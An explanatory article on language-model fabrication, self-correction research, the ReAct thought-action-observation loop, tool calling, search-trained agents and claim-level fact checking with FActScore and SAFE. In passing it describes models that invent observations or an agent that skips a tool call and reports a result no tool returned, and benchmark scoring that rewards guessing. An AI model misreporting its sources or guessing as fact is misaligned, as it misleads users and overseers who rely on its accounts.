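# Checking a language model's claims against outside sources, and the thought-action-observation loop

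## Why does a model need an outside source to check its claims?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities from its context and its weights. The context is all the text the model has as input at that step: the user's question, any documents that came with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model's predictions fitted a very large body of text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with no document in its context.

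A language model generates text from probabilities, without looking anything up. A high probability means that a continuation resembles the text the model learned from. True sentences often do, which is why models answer so many questions correctly, but false ones can resemble it just as closely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

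Each of those dates is a fabrication, meaning content that a model states as fact although nothing in its training or context supports it. The term in most of the literature is "hallucination", which often covers any plausible falsehood. A false claim that a model repeats from its training data is not a fabrication.

### Why models guess

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large corpus. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a corpus without a single error leads to a model that makes them. Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, true and false. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold (1 divided by the number of possible errors), and as an error otherwise. Then test this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors.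 The rate at which the model itself produces errors obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero. Birthdays are a bad case. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern links people to dates, so a classifier that never saw a given birthday cannot work it out from the others. Its misclassification rate is high and the model's error rate has to be high too.

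For arbitrary facts like these, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A base model, one fresh from pretraining, should err at least that often. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of using the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, and large models seldom get it wrong.

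A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and later training could teach a model to give that answer when it has nothing to go on. Kalai and colleagues think the field's benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a date picked at random has an expected score of 1/365, so a model that guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. At a confidence threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the expected score only for a model that is right more than nine times in ten. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it is less clear how much of the fabrication in deployed models this kind of grading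 explains, since Kalai and colleagues argue for the link without measuring it.

### What makes a source "outside"

An outside source is text or data that the model did not generate, such as a web page, a database or a file. The model reaches it through a tool, a program such as a search engine that runs outside the model and returns a result. The software around the model puts that result into the context, and the model goes on writing with the new text in view. (Agents repeat this in a loop of reasoning, tool call and returned text.)

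*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Whatever the model writes, including a second draft, is a sample from that distribution. A page that a search engine returns is not, and in that sense it comes from outside the model's distribution. This differs from the standard machine learning term "out-of-distribution", which describes an input that differs substantially from the training data, such as an oddly twisted riddle. A Wikipedia article is ordinary text that a model may have trained on many times, but it is still an outside source when a tool returns it, because the model did not write it.

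It may seem pointless to hand a model a page that it has already trained on. The facts that appear only once show why it isn't. If a single obituary in the corpus gives somebody's date of birth, the weights may retain nothing usable of it. With the obituary in the context, the date stands there in full and the model only has to copy it. (Whether it does so when its weights favour another date is a separate matter.)

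Grounding means tying a statement to a source that supports it. A grounded statement can still be false if the source is wrong, though readers easily assume it is true. Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July and cites a page on his university's website. Anyone checking this has to find out whether the page exists, whether it gives 3 July, and whether that date is right. The model may have invented the page or cited a real one that doesn't mention his birthday, or the page may say 3 July because somebody typed the wrong date. A search tool can usually establish whether the page exists, and it gives the model the page's wording so that the model can check whether it supports the claim. It can establish whether the claim is true only as far as the source is reliable.

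Some checking systems include this restriction in their instructions. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for verifying search agents' answers, requires a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "not found" on each point, based only on the retrieved documents. The explanation that came with the candidate answer does not count as evidence. A "supported" verdict therefore means that a document confirms the point, but the document could be wrong.

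### Can the model check itself?

In 2023 there seemed to be strong evidence that a model could not fix its answers simply by rereading them, without the time and expense of a search. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and answered again using the review, with no outside information. GPT-4's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The total drop was only 13 questions in a sample of 200, but after two rounds every model scored below its starting point on every test. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on commonsense questions. Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues traced some of these to experimenters who used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that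 help, the models could not identify which of their answers were good, and when prompted to look for problems they changed good answers as well as bad ones.

That result holds less well for newer models, though how much less depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran a similar procedure on five newer models and found that, pooled across the models, revision improved scores on every benchmark. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, it rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%, because revision changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. A plausible reason for the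 difference is that the model has the logical formula in its context and can test a proposed solution against each clause, whereas a question about someone's birthday contains nothing it can use to check an answer such as 3 July.

The best case for a model checking its own facts is a procedure called Chain-of-Verification. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that would test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and then rewrite the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a fresh prompt that leaves out the draft, so it cannot copy a mistake from it. In the paper's example, a draft list of politicians from New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits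 her.

With Llama 65B, an open model of that period, only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. In short biographies, the share of facts for which an automatic checker found support rose from 55.9% to 63.7% with separate questions, and to 71.4% when the model also explicitly compared each answer with the draft. The biographies also shrank, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. These averages imply roughly nine supported facts per biography before and after, while unsupported facts fell from about seven to between three and four. So the method is useful mostly for removing unsupported facts, and it adds little new information. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, scored lower overall (61.6%) but did better on very rare facts.

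How can a model fail to produce a fact and yet catch the error? Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and found that the ability to recognise a fact appeared before the ability to state it. Commercial models show the same gap. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When the question contained a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Where the training data hold too little, as with old lottery draws, neither ability emerges. A self-check can therefore rescue half-known facts and has little to offer on the ones a model barely met, where fabrication is most likely. (The parallel with Chain-of-Verification is loose: Davidson and colleagues tested yes-or-no recognition, while Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results from open questions,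 because the model tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposed.)

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have not changed this much on questions of fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) evaluates 14 of them on questions without documents or tools. For most of the models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce hallucinations, and GPT-5 mini hallucinated more. Some of the longer reasoning contained made-up details that supported the answer the model already favoured. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning effort barely changed accuracy, and that it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

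*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) also tested Chain-of-Verification without tools, asking four models about molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies (the energy a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements). On formation energies, the error rate was 29.5% with the procedure and 31.3% without it, which the paper counts as no improvement. The models lacked the reference values and could not get them by asking themselves more questions. Correction with tools lowered the error rate.

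### Why the check repeats the draft's mistakes

A language model's self-checks do not miss errors at random, because the model uses the same weights to write the draft and to check it, and usually has the draft in its context when checking. If each check did miss one error in five at random, two checks would miss only one in 25, and adding more checks would keep improving accuracy.

The context is the easier of the two to deal with. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw that models tend to repeat their own fabrications when these are in the context, so the researchers hid the draft. In ordinary reasoning, the draft stays in the context. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models write after they first arrive at a candidate answer, and over 90% of these reflections confirmed that answer. Many of the answers were correct, so the figure alone proves little. But *Not All Test-Time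 Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared answers given without any reasoning to those given after full reasoning, and found that the initial answer often survived even when it was wrong.

Hiding a model's draft from it does not change the weights it uses to check the claims. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without being told which model had written each answer. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This does not hold for every model and task. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5 had more trouble with errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro than with its own.

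A model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates. The disagreement is a warning that needs no outside tool, but it doesn't reveal the correct date, which is in autumn. There is also no such warning when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies these mistakes and recommends bringing in a different model. Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error on some questions, and Llama3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of them.

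Other figures are less encouraging. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 9.6%, which measures how often the other model makes the same error at all. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, largely on multiple-choice tests with few wrong options. Davidson and colleagues found that even on stock prices, where Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 were each more than 90% accurate, their errors coincided at more than twice the rate expected by chance. A second model catches some of what the first one misses, but its errors are not independent, presumably because both models learned from much the same text.

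A retrieved page's contents do not depend on the weights that produced the draft, and the page can contain a fact that those weights never stored. Retrieved pages have errors too, though, and more and more pages are written by language models. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval also does not change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for guessing a date.

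## How does the thought-action-observation loop work?

A model with a search tool still has to decide what to search for, read the results and judge whether it has seen enough to answer. An agent (here, a language model together with its tools and the software that runs them) does this in a loop. The model writes a thought, which is a sentence or two of reasoning, and then an action, such as a search query. The software, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the context as an observation. The model then writes its next thought.

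*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop. Its name combines "reasoning" and "acting", which researchers had mostly studied separately until then. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it gets no outside information along the way. Systems such as WebGPT searched the web but did not write out their reasoning. Training them took a lot of expensive human feedback, whereas ReAct needed only a prompt with a few worked examples.

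### The formalism

At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. It chooses the action from its context, which is the record of everything so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible action in that context. In ReAct the language model is the policy.

An agent's action space, A, normally contains only actions that do something outside the agent, such as running a search or clicking a button. ReAct enlarges it to

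Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. A thought is an action âₜ taken from L. It has no effect on the outside world, so no observation follows, and the only thing that changes is the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

After a search, the context gains the action and also an observation, whose content depends on what Wikipedia (or whatever the tool searches) contains.

Writing a thought can help a model choose its next action, even though the thought adds no new information. A language model predicts each token from its context, and the right next action may be hard to predict from a question and three pages of search results. A thought such as "I still need the date of the second magazine" makes the right query much more probable. A false thought can do harm because it also stays in the context and influences everything that follows.

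Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and left those weights unchanged. They wrote a few complete trajectories by hand, with thoughts, actions and observations, and put these at the start of the prompt for the model to imitate. They used six trajectories for one dataset and three for another, and adding more did not help.

For questions of fact, the agent had three actions:

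- **search[entity]** returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns five similar titles.
- **lookup[string]** returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser.
- **finish[answer]** ends the task with that answer.

In one of the handwritten examples, the question is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The opening of the Milhouse page doesn't give the answer, so the next action is to look up "named after", which returns a sentence about Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker search system than the best available in 2022, to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look for.

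### One question, line by line

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" takes its main example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The example question asks which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple originally designed the remote for. The model has to find the program first, and then find what else controls it.

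| Step | Thought (the model writes this) | Action (the model writes this) | Observation (the harness writes this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It needs to look up the Apple Remote and find the program. | search[Apple Remote] | The start of the article, which names the Front Row media program. |
| 2 | The program is Front Row, so it needs to find what else controls Front Row. | search[Front Row] | No page has that exact name. The similar titles include "Front Row (software)". |
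| 3 | The search failed, and the software page looks like the right one. | search[Front Row (software)] | The start of the article, which says that an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys control the program. |
| 4 | The answer must be the keyboard function keys. | finish[keyboard function keys] | None, because the task is over. |

The answer is right. With chain of thought and no tools, the same model wrongly assumed that the remote was for Apple TV, and from that it reached the answer "iPhone, iPad, and iPod Touch". Yao and colleagues also ran a version that could act but had no thoughts. It made the same three searches and had the function keys in its context, but it answered "yes". In this example, the model got the fact from its observations and used its thoughts to turn that fact into an answer, though a single example can't show how often that happens.

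### Who writes the observation?

A language model treats the whole trajectory as one piece of text to continue. Its prompt contains several examples in which a line labelled "Observation" follows a search, so an observation is the most probable continuation after a search, and the model will write one unless something stops it. The result would read like the first sentence of a Wikipedia article, but the model would have generated it from its weights and labelled it as retrieved text. Fabrication here would be especially damaging because every later thought would use the invented text as evidence.

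The usual safeguard is a stop sequence, a string at which the software generating the text has to halt. For a ReAct prompt, that string is the label that opens an observation line. Each turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the whole context.
2. The model writes a thought and an action, and the software halts it when it begins an observation line.
3. The harness reads the action line, picks out the name of the tool and the search term, and runs the search.
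4. The harness writes the result after the observation label and sends the longer context back to the model.

*ALR²* (2024) also uses the Apple Remote question. Command-R, a model from the company Cohere, had to write out the relevant facts from a long context before answering it. The model correctly wrote that Apple designed the remote for Front Row, but then falsely wrote that the Siri Remote "is also compatible with the program", and answered "Siri Remote". Both sentences appeared under the heading of retrieved facts, although the model had generated them. In ReAct, the harness copies the text from the page, so this kind of error can enter only through a thought.

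Since 2023, developers have built the same arrangement into their models, calling it function calling or tool calling. The harness sends the model a machine-readable description of each tool, listing its name, purpose and arguments. Developers train the model to write a structured call when it needs a tool, usually in JSON (a common data format), followed by a special token that ends its turn and stops generation. The harness then checks the call against the description, runs the tool, and returns the result in a type of message reserved for tool output.

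Function calling does the job of the stop sequence more reliably. A ReAct harness has to find the action in free text, and it fails if the model words the line slightly differently or puts an explanation before it. Function calling also needs no worked examples in the prompt. Neither method controls what the model writes in its own text, so an agent can still skip the call and describe a result that no tool returned.

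### The results of 2022

Yao and colleagues tested the loop on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims that a system has to label as supported, refuted or without enough evidence. The model, PaLM-540B, received only the question or claim and had to find any evidence itself. That model is long out of date, so its scores are now of historical interest, but Yao and colleagues also examined why each method failed, and that analysis remains more relevant.

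| Method, with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority answer of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority answer, with ReAct if the answers disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, with majority answer if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |

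On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. True and false claims in this dataset may differ only in a small detail, and accurate sources help most with details. On HotpotQA, however, ReAct scored two points below chain of thought and slightly below the same model answering without reasoning or search.

To find out why, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method. Fabrication accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. In most of the remaining failures, for both methods, the answer was right but its wording didn't match the reference answer.

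Chain of thought got 70.6% of the questions wrong. If the sample is representative, fabrication caused the wrong answer on about 40% of all questions. ReAct avoided those failures, but it made reasoning errors on 34% of all questions, compared with about 11% for chain of thought, and bad searches accounted for another 17%. These added failures also come to about 40% of all questions, so ReAct got about as many wrong as chain of thought did.

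Some of the reasoning errors came from the format. ReAct had to alternate thoughts, actions and observations on these tasks, whereas chain of thought can arrange its steps in any order. In one frequent error, the model kept repeating its previous thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because they always took the most probable next token. The weak search tool probably caused some of the other errors. It needed the exact name of a page and returned only five sentences, and the model often couldn't recover after an uninformative result.

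Exact-match scoring gives full credit to a right answer that rests on made-up facts. Hand labelling found fabricated facts or reasoning in 14% of chain of thought's right answers and 6% of ReAct's. So "no fabrication" applies only to ReAct's failures, and even for those, zero cases in a sample of about 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Some reference answers were also out of date. One was for a question about the size of a hotel, which had grown since the dataset's creators wrote the question. Of the four methods, only ReAct found the current figure.

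Combining the two methods helped because they fail on different questions. The last two rows of the table show combinations that use simple rules to switch between them. In one, the model answers the question many times with chain of thought, and ReAct takes over if no answer gets at least half the votes. This rule treats disagreement among the answers, as with the three birthdays for Adam Kalai, as a sign that the model should search. In the other, ReAct goes first, and the majority vote takes over if ReAct has no answer after seven steps (five on FEVER). The better combination on each dataset beat ReAct alone, scoring 35.1 against 27.4 on HotpotQA and 64.6 against 60.9 on FEVER. The combinations also needed only three to five chain-of-thought samples to match the score that voting alone reached with 21.

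When ReAct runs out of steps and falls back on the majority vote, the final answer comes from the model's weights rather than from outside sources, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell. The fallback raises accuracy on a benchmark, but for fact checking it would often be better to report that the search found nothing.

### Do the thoughts matter?

Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on planning tasks, which are the subject of the main objection to their work. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent might have to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet. With its best prompt, ReAct succeeded in 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the version without thoughts. Yao and colleagues attributed the difference to the thoughts, which the agent used to break the goal into parts and track its progress.

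In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) repeated the experiment with newer models, changing one part of the prompt at a time. First they moved all the thoughts in the examples to the beginning, so that the model no longer alternated between thinking and acting. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 27.6% to 46.6% and GPT-4 from 23.3% to 43.3%, while Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. Then they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 30%, about the same as its original 27.6%.

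Changing the examples had a much larger effect. A standard ReAct prompt for ALFWorld includes two solved examples of the same task type as the new task. When both examples came from a different type, the success rate fell to 1.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6.6% for Claude Opus and zero for GPT-4, although the household and the permitted actions were the same. Replacing names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", was enough to cause a large drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating similar examples and that ReAct's gains were not evidence of reasoning.

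A peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), followed a year later. It adds results for agents with no thoughts. One version of GPT-4 succeeded in 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with them.

The evidence about the examples is strong, since every model's performance collapsed. The evidence against the thoughts is more mixed. The placebo cut Claude Opus from 56.6% to 30%, so the content of the thoughts apparently mattered for that model, which also did better with thoughts than without. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60 games per condition, which makes differences of about ten points hard to interpret. Formatting also affects the results. GPT-4o scored zero in every condition on ALFWorld because it kept adding justifications to its actions, which the harness couldn't read.

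These findings may not fully apply to fact checking. Verma and colleagues say they are interested in planning, and they did not test HotpotQA or FEVER. The rules of the household are fixed, so a prompt can set out the whole plan in advance: find the object, take it, carry it to the right place. In the Apple Remote question, however, the second search depends on the name "Front Row", which the model learns only from the first observation. The model therefore has to act, read and act again, whether or not it writes a thought in between.

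The case for searching rests on the observations. Adding thoughts raised ReAct's scores by only 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER, which suggests that they contributed little on factual questions. A fact-checking agent therefore loses very little if Verma and colleagues are right about the thoughts. Their point about the examples could matter more. The examples in the HotpotQA prompts were HotpotQA questions, and nobody in this exchange tried another kind, so a prompt that checks one sort of claim well might do badly on another. This is one reason to train models to use the loop instead of teaching it through examples in the prompt.

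### Training with a live search engine

Yao and colleagues had already tried training models to use the loop. Smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion weights, did worse with ReAct prompts than with any other prompts. The researchers then trained them on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer, and ReAct became the best method. The trained 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one. Training on answers alone, or on chains of thought, worked much worse. Yao and colleagues argue that these two kinds of training teach a model to memorise facts, some of them possibly fabricated, while training on trajectories teaches it to look facts up.

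A model trained this way is still copying somebody else's trajectories. With reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own trajectories, a reward measures how each one turned out, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more probable. *Search-R1* (2025) applies this to a model that can call a search engine in the middle of its reasoning. When the model writes a query between two special tags, the harness runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues reasoning and can search again. Two models trained like this improved on retrieval-augmented baselines, which answer with the help of retrieved passages, by averages of 41% and 20%. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 42. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a similar method that uses no human-written reasoning steps. The model learns when to search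 from a reward based on the final outcome.

Observations cause a technical problem in this kind of training. A trajectory is a single sequence of tokens, but the model wrote only some of them, and the rest came from the search engine. In simplified form, the training changes the weights in the direction of

Σₜ mₜ · R · ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t, R measures how much better or worse than usual the trajectory turned out, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make yₜ more probable. The factor mₜ is the mask. It is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine, so the retrieved tokens drop out of the sum.

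Without the mask, training would make the model more likely to produce the text of retrieved pages after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one, even if the pages were accurate. This wouldn't teach it to search well, because the model didn't write those words. Retrieved passages are also often much longer than the model's own thoughts and queries, so they could dominate the update. Worst of all, rewarding the model for predicting search results trains it to write them itself, which the stop sequence exists to prevent. The early ReAct training had no such mask, and the smaller PaLM models learned to reproduce whole trajectories, including the observations. The mask affects only what the model learns to write, and the model still reads the retrieved text before generating its next token.

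Rewarding the final answer also rewards lucky guesses, as most benchmarks do, and masking doesn't fix that. When the model can already answer a question from its weights, it can earn the reward without using the observations. So this training makes a model better at reaching right answers with a search engine, but doesn't necessarily teach it to state only what it found.

### The loop in current agents

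Agents in 2026 still run this loop, but usually without a written "Thought" line. *Reasoning and Acting*, an undated guide on a personal website, distinguishes a ReAct loop, in which the model writes a thought before every action, from a plain agent loop, in which the model makes a call, reads the result and makes the next call. Many current systems fall between the two. A reasoning model often works through the problem at length before it makes a call, but the harness keeps this text separate from the answer and may not show it to the user. The model can also request several searches at once and run for far more than the seven steps that Yao and colleagues allowed.

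The search tool has also changed. DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, has a ReAct example that uses the same Apple Remote question. In it, one search returns several passages, including entries on the iTunes Remote and the Siri Remote. The model no longer needs the exact name of a page, but it now has to ignore two remotes that could be mistaken for the answer.

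Each turn of the loop adds time and expense because the model has to process the growing context again after every action. Bhambri and colleagues estimate that their ALFWorld experiments used about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens for 134 games. A chat product that must reply within five seconds has time for only a few turns, which limits how many claims it can check.

The harness's record of calls and results is the most useful source for checking an agent's answer, because it contains only the searches that the harness actually ran and the text that came back. The model writes the thoughts itself, so they can contain fabrications like anything else it writes.

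## How is each claim in an answer checked with a search tool?

An answer of a few paragraphs can contain dozens of separate statements, and searching for the whole text at once would return little of use. Sentences are often too large a unit as well. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Checkers therefore take an answer apart and run the search loop on each piece. Most follow roughly this order:

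1. Extract the claims that evidence could settle, leaving out opinions and instructions.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself.
3. Turn the claim into one or more search queries.
4. Retrieve evidence.
5. Give a verdict: supported, contradicted or not enough evidence.
6. Search again if the evidence is inconclusive, or stop.
7. Keep, correct or delete the claim in the answer.

### One answer, claim by claim

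Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, demonstrate their checker on an answer to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The version below shortens that answer and adds a fourth sentence, about moons, to bring in some further difficulties:

> No, Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. Jupiter's density is 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's is 0.69. This is because Jupiter is mostly gas, while Saturn contains a larger share of solid material. It also has more moons than any other planet, which makes it the more impressive of the two.

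A search can't settle which planet is more impressive, so the checker drops that part. Six claims remain, because the second and third sentences contain two each. In the claim about moons, "it" has to become "Saturn", or the search might return pages about Jupiter. That claim also needs a date, because astronomers keep finding moons.

Short answers need rewriting too. In an example from *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a system is asked who plays Harley in the television series *Stuck in the Middle* and answers "Jenna Ortega". A name by itself is neither true nor false, so the claim to check is that Jenna Ortega plays Harley in *Stuck in the Middle*.

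The searches in this table illustrate the procedure and do not come from a real run.

| Claim | Thought | Action | Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. | A page that compares the planets should settle this. | search[Jupiter Saturn density comparison] | A table gives 1.33 g/cm³ for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. | Contradicted |
| Jupiter's density is 1.33 g/cm³. | An encyclopedia entry should give the figure. | search[Jupiter mean density] | The entry gives 1.33 g/cm³. | Supported |
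| Saturn's density is 0.69 g/cm³. | The same kind of entry should do. | search[Saturn mean density] | The entry gives 0.69 g/cm³. | Supported |
| Jupiter is mostly gas. | This is about what the planet consists of. | search[Jupiter composition] | Jupiter consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. | Supported |
| Saturn contains a larger share of solid material than Jupiter. | This needs figures for both planets. | search[Saturn Jupiter solid core share of mass] | Estimates of both cores vary, and no result compares the solid shares. | Not enough evidence |
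| As of 2026, Saturn has more known moons than any other planet. | Any page that ranks the planets might do. | search[planet with most moons] | An article from February 2023 gives Jupiter 92 moons and Saturn 83. | None yet, because the article is old |
| (the same claim) | A more recent count is needed. | search[Saturn new moons 2025] | An article from March 2025 gives Saturn 274, far more than Jupiter. | Supported |

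If the checker had stopped after one search on the moons, it would have marked a true claim as false. It also ran two searches that it didn't need, since the first observation already contained both densities. (The answer even contradicts itself on this point, and a careful model could have noticed that without searching.)

Fang and Mackenzie's system has only two labels, "factual" and "not factual". The claims about solid material and density would both have to be labeled "not factual", although the evidence contradicts only the claim about density. In their demonstration, the original answer produced five claims and scored 60%, so the system judged three of them factual.

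Repairing the answer takes more than correcting or deleting each claim separately. The first sentence has to become "Yes, Jupiter is denser than Saturn". If the checker then deletes only the unsupported claim about solid material, the third sentence reads "This is because Jupiter is mostly gas", which makes no sense as a reason for Jupiter being denser. The checker should delete the whole sentence. But a checker that stores the claims as a plain list has no record of the "because", so it can't detect the problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) therefore has its model identify causes, comparisons, attributions and similar links in a sentence before writing out the claims.

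### From FActScore to SAFE

Researchers first used this procedure mainly to score models. In FActScore, the score of an answer y is the share of its facts that a chosen knowledge source C supports:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of facts in the answer, and the term in the sum is 1 for each fact a that C supports and 0 for any other. A model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that C does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. These assumptions suit biographies checked against Wikipedia fairly well. Equal weights are a problem for the Jupiter answer, which scores 67% because four of its six claims have support, even though it gets the question wrong.

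Min and colleagues hired freelancers to label the facts in biographies of 183 people. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model. Human verdicts are therefore not perfectly reliable, even on material the researchers chose because it was easy to judge.

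Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduces an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two points of the human score, but a variant can get close to the total while misjudging individual facts. As a checker, ChatGPT judged single facts better than a small Llama model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, which raised the total. The Llama variant erred in both directions, and for two of the three systems the errors largely cancelled out. For PerplexityAI they did not, and the variant estimated that 61.6% of facts were supported, where humans had found 71.5%. The Chain-of-Verification paper reports the same 61.6% as PerplexityAI's score, so PerplexityAI's apparent deficit there may come partly from the checker.

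A model can also raise its FActScore by writing less, since the score counts only the facts that an answer contains. SAFE, a checker from 2024, addresses this and uses the open web instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into individual facts and has GPT-3.5 check them through Google Search. The accompanying score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the facts that are supported) and recall (the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1). K is the number of facts that people would want in such an answer. An answer with 40 supported facts out of 50 has a precision of 80%. If K is 100, its recall is 40% and its F1@K is 53%.

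The choice of source may matter less than one would expect. *FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia retriever in place of Google. Its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported facts 0.82. (Two checkers can count the same number of false facts without picking the same ones, though.)

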